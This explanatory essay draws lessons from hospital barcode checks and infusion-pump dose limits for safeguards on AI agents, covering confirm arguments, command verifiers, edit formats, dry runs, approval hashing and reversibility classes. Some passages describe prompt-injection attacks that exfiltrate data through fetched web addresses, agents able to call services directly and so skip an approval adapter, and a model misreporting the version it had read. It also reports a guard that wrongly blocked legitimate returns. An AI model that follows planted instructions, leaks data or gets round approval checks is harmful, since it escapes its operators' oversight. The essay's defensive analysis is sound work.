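A barcode check works because the information it compares comes from different sources. The order comes from a doctor, the wristband from whoever admitted the patient, and the barcode on the package from the manufacturer. If a nurse picks up the wrong box, the order stays the same, so the software can detect the mismatch.

A workaround can destroy that independence while the check still runs. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode on the doorframe, the software finds a match, but the scan shows only that the nurse had the copy. Somebody else may be in the bed. An override would at least appear in the log, whereas this scan is recorded as a successful check.

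Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its writer watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied the drug's label from the prescribing software and pasted it in, which made the system compare the order with itself instead of with the drug.

Only 53% of ISMP's respondents said they had fully taken steps against scanning substitute barcodes. One reported barrier was that nurses can find images of barcodes online. Because the respondents chose to take part, the figure for all hospitals could well be lower.

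ISMP's advice on pharmacy labels follows the same logic. For a ready-made bag of medicine, it wants pharmacies to leave their own barcode off the label, so that the nurse has to scan the manufacturer's barcode, which identifies the bag itself. The pharmacy prints its label for a particular order, so a scan of that label would match the order even if a technician had stuck it on the wrong bag. For a drug that the pharmacy mixes into a bag of fluid, ISMP recommends that the pharmacy's label cover the manufacturer's barcode, because that barcode identifies only the fluid. The pharmacy's label is then the best evidence of what is in the bag, but it is weaker evidence than the manufacturer's barcode on a ready-made bag, because it relies on the pharmacy having mixed the drug correctly.

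Designers of agent tools can easily build a check that isn't independent. A common precaution is to give a dangerous function an extra argument, so that a call to delete a table fails unless it includes "confirm: true". The model can satisfy this forcing function without rechecking anything, because it writes the confirmation in the same output as the table's name and from the same belief about which table is which. If it has confused the live database with the test one, it will confirm the wrong deletion as readily as the right one. Scanning a copy of a patient's barcode from the doorframe has the same flaw, because the scan doesn't check which patient is in the bed.

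A required argument may still help a little, since it draws attention to the danger, much as a warning in the tool's description does, and might prompt some models to check again. As a safeguard, though, it should be classed as a warning.

Requiring an agent to enter more text doesn't necessarily make a check more effective. Some websites make people type a project's name before deleting the project, which interrupts anyone clicking out of habit. A model already has the name in its context and can easily copy it.

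Comparing the agent's call with something the agent did not write would help. When a task starts, the developer's software could store the name of the task's database where the agent cannot edit it. The delete function would then refuse any call that named a different database. A person's approval can also serve as an independent check, but only if the person sees the actual call or its target, not just a summary written by the agent.

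This kind of check is harder to build for agents than for hospitals. A doctor's order exists as structured data, with separate fields for the drug, dose, route and time, before the nurse acts. The instruction to an agent is often a sentence such as "clean up the old test data", which simple software cannot compare with a tool call. The developer must either write a structured order in advance or compare the call with something else, such as the current state of the files and programs it will affect.

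### Checking shell commands

In the single-author preprint *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested checks of the latter kind on two things coding agents do constantly: running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, and editing code files.

Althoubi distinguishes two ways an action can go wrong. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent gets a message it can respond to, as when a scanner alert stops the wrong tablet. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place and no error appears. This happens when a patient swallows the wrong tablet after someone scans a copied wristband.

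An agent can often recover from a clean failure by trying again, but a silent failure gives it no reason to retry, and later steps build on the damage. Althoubi notes that automatic rollback doesn't solve this, because it starts only when something has reported an error.

The test set for shell commands contains 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. The 1,986 valid ones come from tldr, a collection of examples that people have written and edited. Althoubi made the others by damaging commands in four ways, with 1,986 of each: naming a program that doesn't exist, breaking the syntax, or adding an invalid option in either its long or its short form. (An option, or flag, is a setting such as "-r" that changes what a command does.)

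The verifier checks a command without running it. It looks up whether the program exists, has the shell parse the text, and compares each option with a list taken from the program's help pages. Once it has built that list, the check typically takes under three milliseconds.

| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
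| Both, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Both, plus options except an ambiguous type | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms came from the option check. In each case, the program accepted the option, but the verifier had failed to find it in the help pages. Hospitals have the same problem when a manufacturer changes a product's barcode and nobody tells the pharmacy. The scanner then flags the right drug as wrong because the reference list is out of date.

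Althoubi therefore proposes two levels of response. A missing program or broken syntax blocks the command, while a suspicious option only produces a warning. Hospitals would call these a hard stop and a soft stop, and Althoubi reserves the hard stop for cases where the check is almost certainly right. A false alarm then wastes little more than one of the agent's steps, although blocking urgent work in a hospital can do far more harm.

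The two exact checks caught half of the invalid commands because Althoubi gave half of them exactly the faults that these checks detect. If real agents mostly invent options and rarely misspell a program's name, the share will be much smaller. The tests that established which commands were invalid were also not fully independent of the verifier, although Althoubi describes them as independent. By the paper's own account, both used the same two utilities to detect missing programs and bad syntax, so perfect scores on those errors were guaranteed. For the options, both drew on the help pages.

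The false-alarm figures are more informative, since people wrote the valid commands for other purposes, but the drop from 10.0% to 7.0% may overstate the improvement in practice. Althoubi achieved it by making the check ignore options with a single dash and several letters, and none of the damaged commands contained an invalid option of that type. The check would miss such an option if an agent invented one, and this test could not measure how often that happens.

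### Line numbers, bed numbers and wristbands

The results for code edits are more striking and depend less on how Althoubi chose the errors. An agent editing a file has to specify where the change goes. It can give a position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", or it can quote the existing text and supply the replacement, a format known as search and replace.

Giving a position is dangerous because the file may change after the agent reads it and before its edit arrives. If another edit adds a line near the top, everything below moves down by one line, and lines 40 to 52 hold different code.

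Identifying code by its line number is like identifying a patient by bed number. If the patients have been moved, a nurse told to give a drug to the patient in bed 12 will give it to whoever is there now. Quoted text is more like a wristband, because it moves with the code. If the text is no longer there, the software finds no match and refuses the edit.

Althoubi worked out the correct results of 640 edits to 224 Python files beforehand, so that any edit in the wrong place would show up. The files then drifted, meaning that lines moved or the indentation changed. The table shows how four ways of specifying an edit performed. A unified diff is a standard format that quotes a few lines of context around each change.

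| How the edit finds its place | Correct, no drift | Correct after drift | Silently wrong after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

All four methods worked perfectly when nothing had changed, which may be why the weakness of line numbers is easy to miss. After a one-line shift, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Exact matching never put an edit in the wrong place, but it rejected most edits after drift, so the agent would have to read the file again and retry.

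Approximate matching got almost every edit right, but its rate of silent errors rose to 39.3% when one edit had to change two or more separate places, each with less text to match. For an agent working unattended, a silent error is far worse than a refusal.

A name can also identify the wrong target, as when two patients on a ward share a surname. Some tools let an agent replace a whole function by giving its name, and these replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in an unchanged file, because two functions had the same name.

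A hospital gives each patient a different barcode, but the same few lines of code can appear several times in one file. Exact matching is therefore safe only if the tool refuses to edit when it finds more than one match. When Althoubi let the tool take the first match instead, 2.0% of edits were silently wrong. A patient's wristband can also carry the wrong barcode, and the Scan4Safety study mentions that staff may assume it is correct.

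Althoubi also built a stricter tool that tries an exact match first and accepts an approximate one only if the text is at least 90% similar and clearly closer than the next-best candidate. In 8,320 trials, it silently misplaced one edit. But it completed only about half of the single-place edits after drift, compared with 98% for looser matching. Developers can adjust this tradeoff, and the right setting depends on whether a later check, such as a good set of tests, would catch a bad edit.

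### Valid actions that are still wrong

Nobody yet knows how often these failures happen in real use. Althoubi damaged the commands and shifted the files deliberately. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and nine edits from one of Anthropic's Claude models. All of them were valid, so they provide some evidence about false alarms but none about how many genuine errors the checks would catch. All the tests ran on a single Linux computer, and the edits were to Python code. The advantage of quoted text over line numbers should hold elsewhere, because it follows from how the formats work, but the exact rates may differ.

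The checks also assume an agent that makes honest mistakes. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker can write a flawless command. Althoubi leaves that case to sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach.

Even with an honest agent, the checks test only whether the system can carry out an action as written and in the place it names, not whether the action is a good idea. A command that deletes a live database can have correct syntax, name an installed program and use real options. The verifier would let it run, just as a barcode scanner passes an overdose that the doctor has ordered.

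## Dry runs, previews and undo

A preview can catch some of what those checks let through, because it shows what a valid command would do before the command takes effect. Medicine has little to match this, since a nurse cannot give a dose provisionally, look at the result and withdraw it. An antidote can compensate for an error, but it doesn't restore the patient's earlier state. Naloxone, the antidote for an opioid overdose, blocks the opioid's effect but leaves the opioid in the body, so the patient may stop breathing again when the naloxone wears off. It also can't repair any harm the overdose has already done.

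Software can often delay or undo an action. A database can wait for confirmation before making a deletion permanent, and a file system can restore yesterday's version of a document. Agent developers can therefore use safeguards that hospitals mostly can't, and hospital trials offer little guidance on how well these safeguards work.

### Dry runs, saved plans and staged changes

A dry run executes a command in a mode that reports what it would change and changes nothing. Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, makes dry runs part of ordinary work. Teams use it to set up servers, networks and databases from a written description called a configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan in three steps:

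1. It reads the current state of the objects that already exist.
2. It compares the configuration with that state and notes the differences.
3. It proposes changes that should make the objects match the configuration.

If the user stops there, the result is a "speculative plan", which describes the effects but which nobody intends to apply.

Terraform can save its proposed changes to a file, called a saved plan. The user can later pass this file to the "apply" command, which performs only the changes listed in it. The file also holds the full configuration, including any passwords in it, as readable text. A team can therefore leak secrets by circulating plans for review or letting an agent read them.

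A staged change really happens, but other users don't see it yet. In a database, software can open a transaction, delete some rows, count the deleted rows, and then either commit the deletion or roll it back. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) considers the same idea for files, as part of a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language. Each command writes to a separate layer on top of the file system. Committing copies the layer into the real files, and aborting discards it.

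When changes are staged in a separate layer, other programs can't see the new files until the user commits, and after that the user can no longer abort. Gyawali and colleagues therefore propose letting commands change the real files immediately while the system keeps the old versions in case the user wants to undo the changes. Undo gets harder once somebody else has edited the same files.

Some tools don't let changes be staged. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested an MCP tool in *Can You Undo It?* that commits each database change before it returns a result. When they sent a rollback command afterwards, no transaction was open, so the change stayed.

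### A deletion meant for 12 rows

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete 12 test accounts from its customer database. None of them has placed an order, so the agent writes a command that deletes every account with no orders. The command is valid and names the right table. But 48,000 accounts have no orders, and nearly all of them belong to real people who haven't bought anything yet.

In a preview, the software runs a query with the same condition as the deletion and reports how many accounts match before deleting any. Without a preview, the agent learns the number only from a message that it has deleted 48,000 rows.

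The number helps only if something compares it with the expected 12. The model may do so, but it may also conclude that there were more test accounts than anyone realised. It is safer for the software to keep its own record of the expected number, as with the name of the task's database, and refuse the deletion if the count differs. Even if the count matches, the command could have selected the wrong 12 accounts, so a reviewer needs to see which accounts they are.

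Suppose the reviewer rejects the plan. The agent changes the condition to accounts with an email address at the company's test domain, the new preview lists the right 12 accounts, and the reviewer approves. If the software records only "approved", the agent could still run the first command by mistake, and the record would appear to cover it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry showing that Alice approved something doesn't identify what she approved. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns of a similar mix-up, in which several plans are waiting and the system applies a later plan than the one the reviewer read. It recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time.

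Bindschaedler and colleagues link each approval to the approved item with a hash, a short string computed from the item's content that changes if the content does. A ledger that nobody can rewrite records the reviewer's decision, the hash, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the approval rules in force. Just before the irreversible step, a separate program called an adapter checks the item it is about to execute against the hash and rejects the item if they don't match. In the example, the hash would cover the deletion command and the list of 12 accounts, so the adapter would reject the 48,000-row command. If the reviewer edits the item before approving it, the ledger holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

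### When the data change after the preview

A matching hash shows that the command hasn't changed since it was approved, but the data it acts on may have. Suppose the approved command deletes every account at the test domain, and a colleague loads 300 new test accounts before it runs. The command then deletes 312 accounts instead of 12. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), agents that operate a web browser are particularly exposed because a page can change while the model is choosing where to click, and the web has no way to check a page and act on it in a single step.

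A HashiCorp forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains Terraform's partial defence against outdated plans. Terraform gives each new snapshot of its record of the infrastructure a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it was based on, and Terraform rejects the plan as stale unless the latest snapshot has the same number. But this checks only Terraform's own records. If an engineer changes a server by hand, there is no new snapshot and the number still matches. HashiCorp also warns about its hosted service, where a team may review a speculative plan and then start a new run to apply it. If the infrastructure has changed in between, the new run may make changes nobody has reviewed.

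A check on freshness can also be too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file that nothing refers to. Between the agent's read and its write, a second program changed something. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, did not affect it. The table shows the 3,520 scripted trials of each method.

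| What the software does | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes with no check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Checks, then writes in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuses if anything has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Refuses if the row's version number has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Refuses if the conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
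| Locks the row, checks it, then writes | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The researchers chose the share of harmful changes and timed each one to land in the gap between the check and the write, so the 45.5% does not estimate everyday risk. When changes arrived at random moments, checking and then writing separately was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts. With no check, the figure reached 66.0% in one busy configuration. Repeating a preview's checks immediately before the write therefore removes most of the danger, but not all.

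Checking the conditions within the write itself was safe and blocked no harmless writes, but only for conditions that somebody had written down. The tests also included five hazards deliberately left out of those conditions, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. All five got past this check in every trial. Checking the version number caught three of them, because that number changes whenever the row does.

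The version number is also a weaker check when the model supplies it, as with "confirm: true". When the software used the number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used its own record of what the model had read. One small model, Phi-4-mini, misreported the number it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed row.

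An agent also has to respond sensibly to a block. Zheng and colleagues studied how four small models responded when any retry would be unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried 48.2% of the time. When the error message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. Larger models may need less help, but a precise error message takes little effort to write.

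For the 12 accounts, the final command should list the account numbers from the preview instead of repeating the condition, so that it can't delete accounts loaded since the preview. It should also require that each one is still a test account, and the software should roll back if the number deleted isn't 12.

Data in other tables can still make a deletion unsafe. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, one program checked for references to a file before deleting it, while another program was adding a reference. The first program missed the new reference in all 100 trials. The researchers prevented this only by making both programs take the same lock, so that one had to wait for the other.

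### When a preview is a forcing function

A preview is a forcing function only if the step that commits the change accepts only a reviewed plan. Terraform alone doesn't ensure this. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats being passed a saved plan file as approval, so it proceeds without asking, whether or not anybody has opened the file. Without a file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for confirmation, but the "-auto-approve" option skips that step, even for deletions. An agent with a command line and the right credentials can therefore make a plan and apply it seconds later without anyone reviewing it.

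Terraform has one safer default. If a script turns off all prompts without approving the plan in some other way, Terraform treats the plan as not approved and the operation fails.

A developer can make the preview compulsory by splitting the credentials. The agent gets a login that can only read the infrastructure, which is enough to produce a plan. A separate pipeline uses a login that can change the infrastructure, and applies only the plan a person has approved. HashiCorp cautions that Terraform can't check whether the two logins give access to the same resources, so the team has to verify that the plan describes the account it will change.

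Bindschaedler and colleagues' design depends on the same split. Their adapter is a forcing function only if it alone holds the credential for the irreversible action. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in an environment where they can access the user's credentials, so an agent could call the service without going through the adapter.

There is little evidence yet on how the design would work in practice. Part of the checking logic made no errors when tested on 999 artificial workflows. The evaluation also included a replay of 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance, but no live system or comparison with existing approval tools.

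In the replay, one rule for automating approvals let short, low-risk machine translations through without review. In about 63% of the cases it added, the human reviewer had originally made a different decision, and the researchers call the rule unsafe. They concede that a valid approval record doesn't show that the approval was right, and that people who see many prompts learn to approve them by habit.

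Designers also have to choose when to check an agent's work. *Cordon* (2026) observes that a later check can cover more of what an agent has done but may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect. It proposes holding a task's pending effects together until a single point before they become final. In the company example, a reviewer could then see the deletion alongside the agent's draft email to the same 12 accounts.

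### Five classes of reversibility

Reviewing every call would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. One way to reduce the reviewing is to let the agent make changes that it can reverse and ask a person about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi propose five "Reversibility Classes" for deciding when to ask.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
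| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

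R1 applies only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Reversing an opioid with naloxone would be R2 at best.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from AI. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything count as irreversible, though R4 also includes unknown tools. For 481 tools, they could also derive a class from the server's own MCP hints, and it differed from the draft label for 118. These included all 13 R2 tools in the comparison, because the hints cannot express compensation. If an agent had to ask a person before using any tool in R2 or above, relying on the hints instead of the labels would remove that check for 20 tools and add it for 41.

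The comparison doesn't show which is right, because the labels are uncertain. Sufi later reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave a class to 148. Only 75 matched the draft label; 67 were higher and six were lower. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, just one stayed in that class. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the agreement might be better across the whole list. Still, whether an agent can fully restore a change seems to be the hardest thing to judge from a tool's description.

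Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as a safeguard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. An attacker had planted instructions in 949 of the runs. The guard they tested requires approval for any call in R2 or above. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

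The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of them. The guard would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule of asking for confirmation before every write. All 11 extra cases depend on the choice to treat fetching a web page as a way for data to escape, which is possible because an agent can put stolen data into the address it requests. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reading, the guard's total fell to 18.

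The guard didn't save people much work either. In the 1,209 runs with no attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for the simple rule. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. The replay can't show how a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

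### Undo that destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing a change works. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit. Each combination gave the same result in all four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
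|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edit to another paragraph | Later work erased | No change made | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Edit to the same line | Later work erased | No change made | No change made |

Restoring the saved copy brought back the file as it stood before the agent touched it, but also erased somebody else's work without an error message. Databases had the same problem. After the agent created a table and another writer added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. A test that only compares the result with the starting point would pass.

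In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, a common command for undoing the last commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. In all of these cases, a guard that first checked for later changes preserved the other person's work but left the agent's change for someone to sort out.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on where it happens. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form and then reopened it, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. In a richer text editor, the text was lost in all three browsers. Labeling a "close tab" tool as simply reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases.

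The researchers ran small tests with invented data on local machines and chose cases likely to expose problems. The second writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover edits made during the undo. Waghmare and Sufi say that their results don't establish that the labels are correct, that recovery is generally reliable or that the system reduces harm in real use. Even so, the failures show that an undo command doesn't make an action safe, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

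### Blocking whatever has no inverse

A stricter policy is to refuse any action that the agent can't reverse. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a similar guard for agents that handle customer service. For each type of business, a person lists which actions reverse which others. Before the agent changes anything, the guard looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

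An exact inverse gets a score equal to the catalogue author's confidence in it. For an action that only compensates, the guard multiplies that confidence by the share of value that remains. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Irreversible actions score zero. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the guard blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists. With a loss of 20%, the compensating step above would score 0.76 and the guard would block the call.

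Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The guard improved the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the score of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The guard blocked 150 of that model's calls to the tool for returning delivered goods, an action that is hard to reverse but may be what the customer wants.

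Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a further test on one model, the researchers left only exact inverses in the catalogue. No airline action has one, so the guard blocked nearly every change. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue. Blocking nearly everything worked about as well as checking what could be undone, presumably because this model's changes were often wrong. The study also can't show how much harm the guard prevented, because the scores measure completed tasks and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

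A hospital that prohibited irreversible actions would give almost no drugs. Irreversibility is a good reason to check an action more carefully, but it doesn't make the action wrong.

### What resists undo

Guards such as POLAR have to rely on someone's guess about how to reverse an action in a third-party service. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services should publish how to reverse their own actions. For each operation, a service would offer an "undo stub", a matching operation that reverses it. Its reply to each call would include an "undo context" with instructions for undoing that particular action and any limits, such as a deadline.

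A service that relies on others would combine their limits. A travel site that books a flight with 24 hours to cancel and a hotel with 48 would give the agent 24 hours to undo the trip. The agent would no longer have to guess what it could undo, because the service, which knows its own limits, would commit to them. This is only a proposal, and each service's developers would have to write the undo operations. Gyawali and colleagues expect that some services could reverse an action but not the payment for it, and that others could offer no undo.

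Payments are hard to undo because a refund is a second transfer. It may arrive late or without the fees, or not at all if the recipient doesn't cooperate. In the meantime, the payer may have missed a bill. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, a refund can be compensation if its cost is known and limited, but it doesn't restore the earlier state.

Disclosure is even harder to undo. An agent that posts a customer's medical details can delete the post, but it can't find every copy or make people forget what they read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 even when the service has a delete button, and under their rules having a backup doesn't allow a company to lower that class. A message has the same problem, and the recipient may also act on it. If an agent tells a supplier to cancel an order and sends a correction an hour later, the supplier may already have sold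 the goods to someone else.

Outgoing messages and payments are best checked before they leave the company. Some email programs have an "undo send" button that works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, which makes it a staged change rather than a true undo. A developer can delay an agent's messages and payments in the same way, for long enough that a person can read them.

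## Dose limits in infusion pumps and numeric caps for agents

A numeric cap blocks any payment above a set amount without anyone having to review it, whereas a delay of a few minutes prevents a mistake only if someone checks the payment in that time. Hospitals have long experience with such limits in infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites a survey in which 89.5% of US hospitals used "smart" pumps in 2018. These pumps compare each programmed dose with stored limits.

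Unlike a barcode scanner, a smart pump that is not connected to the hospital's records cannot check a dose against an order, so it checks whether the dose is within the hospital's accepted range for that drug. This kind of limit is easier to build than a check against an order, but it does not catch errors within the range.

### How a pump checks a dose

A nurse starting an infusion first chooses a care area, such as adult intensive care, and then picks the drug from a list called the drug library. For each drug, the library holds the standard concentrations and the doses that the hospital accepts in that care area. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) describes pumps in Riyadh with room for 30 care areas and 10,000 drug entries. One drug can have several entries. The sedative midazolam, for example,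 has separate entries for patients on a ventilator and patients having a prolonged seizure.

The nurse then enters the dose or rate, and the pump checks it against the drug's soft and hard limits. The nurse can override the soft limit but not the hard one. A third limit, the rate-change limit, triggers a warning when somebody changes a running infusion by more than a set percentage in one step. The nurse can dismiss this warning too.

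Pumps also have a "basic mode", which runs without the library. The nurse enters only a rate in millilitres per hour, so the software has no drug name and no dose limits to apply.

Clinicians can bypass a hard limit by using basic mode on the same pump. According to the Joint Commission, a clinician who hits a hard limit must either enter a value within the limits or program a basic infusion outside the library.

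### A slipped decimal point

A worked example shows what each limit can do. A doctor orders fentanyl, a strong opioid, for a 3.5 kg baby at 1 microgram per kilogram per hour. The syringe holds 5 micrograms per millilitre, so the correct rate is 1 × 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7 ml per hour.

The weight, the concentration and the soft limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour come from Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*. The hard limit of 6 and the rate-change limit of 50% are invented for the example.

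| What the nurse enters | Dose (micrograms/kg/hour) | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 ml/hour, as ordered | 1 | Starts |
| 7 ml/hour instead of 0.7 | 10 | Refuses, because the dose is above the hard limit |
| 3.5 ml/hour, when the order was for 0.35 | 5 | Warns, then starts if the nurse confirms |
| 1.4 ml/hour instead of 0.7, at the start | 2 | Starts with no warning |
| 1.4 ml/hour, when changing a running infusion from 0.7 | 2 | Warns of a 100% change, then continues if the nurse confirms |
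| 7 ml/hour in basic mode | 10 | Starts with no warning |

The second and third rows show the same slip, but only one triggers a hard stop. A hard limit has to allow the highest doses, so a tenfold error from a low starting dose can fall below it.

None of the limits catches the wrong drug at a plausible dose. If the order is for morphine but the nurse loads fentanyl, selects fentanyl and enters 1 microgram per kilogram per hour, the dose is within the pump's limits for fentanyl. A barcode scan might catch this error.

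Kuitunen and colleagues tested their proposed limits before a neonatal unit in Helsinki began using them. They based the test cases partly on errors that staff had reported, and programmed pumps for two imaginary babies. None of the 32 cases with usual doses triggered an alert, but all 32 tenfold errors did. Of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors, 38 triggered an alert. When they entered one drug's usual rate for another drug, only 24 of 98 cases triggered an alert. Fentanyl's rates never triggered one on a pump set for dopamine, because they were too low to exceed dopamine's upper limit. The tests covered four drugs and only soft limits, which nurses can override, and did not measure whether a busy nurse would act on an alert.

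Nurses catch some wrong-drug errors themselves. In one year, nurses at the Riyadh hospital cancelled 10,017 infusions that Waterson and colleagues classed as wrong-drug selections. On average, they cancelled after 27 seconds. It's impossible to tell from the pump logs how many wrong selections nobody noticed. Waterson works for the company that makes the pumps.

### What 13.7 million infusions show

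*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, September 2026) covers the largest recent set of pump logs, with 13,749,759 infusions at 90 institutions. All its authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data come from a single type of pump between 2014 and 2020.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Share that staff overrode | Alerts counted as leading to reprogramming |
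|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None (no override exists) | 289,650 (68.0%) |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 (18.9%) |
| Large single change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 (13.1%) |
| All | 33.3 | 96.4% of the alerts that staff could override | 425,898 |

One infusion can trigger several alerts, so the overall figure of 33.3 alerts per 100 infusions doesn't mean that a third of infusions had an alert, although Souza and colleagues describe it that way in their discussion.

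Hard limits look the most useful in the last column partly because of how a "good catch" is defined. Souza and colleagues use the term for an alert that leads to reprogramming, and they count every hard-limit event as one. That count would include cases where a nurse hit the limit and then ran the same rate in basic mode, and cases where the limit blocked a correct but unusual dose.

The other two rows are more informative, because staff could have ignored those warnings. They changed the programming after 136,248 of the warnings, or about one for every 97 library infusions. Some of those changes probably prevented harm, but the study didn't measure harm, and its data can't show whether the original doses were wrong.

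The override rates are also hard to interpret. Souza and colleagues suggest that many alerts concern expected changes, such as when a nurse raises a dose step by step until it works. Staff may also dismiss warnings out of habit. The logs don't include the drug names or the reasons for overrides, so researchers can't use them to tell which overrides were sensible and which were dangerous.

Staff ran 542,051 infusions, about 4%, in basic mode. Hospitals that used the library for at least 95% of infusions did not have a significantly lower override rate than the rest. A hospital can therefore use the library for nearly all infusions while its staff still override almost every alert.

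### Errors and harm at the bedside

Researchers at a children's hospital in Cincinnati analysed about 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit over three years (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*). Nurses tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times, in one case with 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five could have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly, which nurses did by programming two to four times the dose.

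Fifteen out of 20 comes from a small sample, but it is better evidence of prevented overdoses than counting every block as a success. The 160 hard stops amount to about one in 2,300 infusion starts, which suggests that dangerous attempts are rare. Hard-limit alerts were nearly 60 times as common in the Baxter data. The studies cover different drugs and patients, but a gap that wide probably also reflects where hospitals set their limits.

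That rarity helps explain why studies of everyday errors find so little benefit. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, had observers check 2,008 infusions at 16 English NHS trusts. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% with other pumps. But only 640 infusions ran on smart pumps, so at Cincinnati's rate the observers would have expected to see no hard stops. They also could not see errors that a pump had already stopped. Lyons and colleagues did not design the study to detect a difference between pump types.

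A dose limit would also not catch most of the errors in such studies, because a rate that differs from the order is often still acceptable for the drug. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol for the English study, describes an earlier survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that a stand-alone smart pump would have prevented one of these 51 errors.

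Harm was uncommon. The English observers judged 1.1% of infusions to have a potentially harmful error. AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017) summarises an American study in which 60% of infusions had at least one error but patients were rarely harmed.

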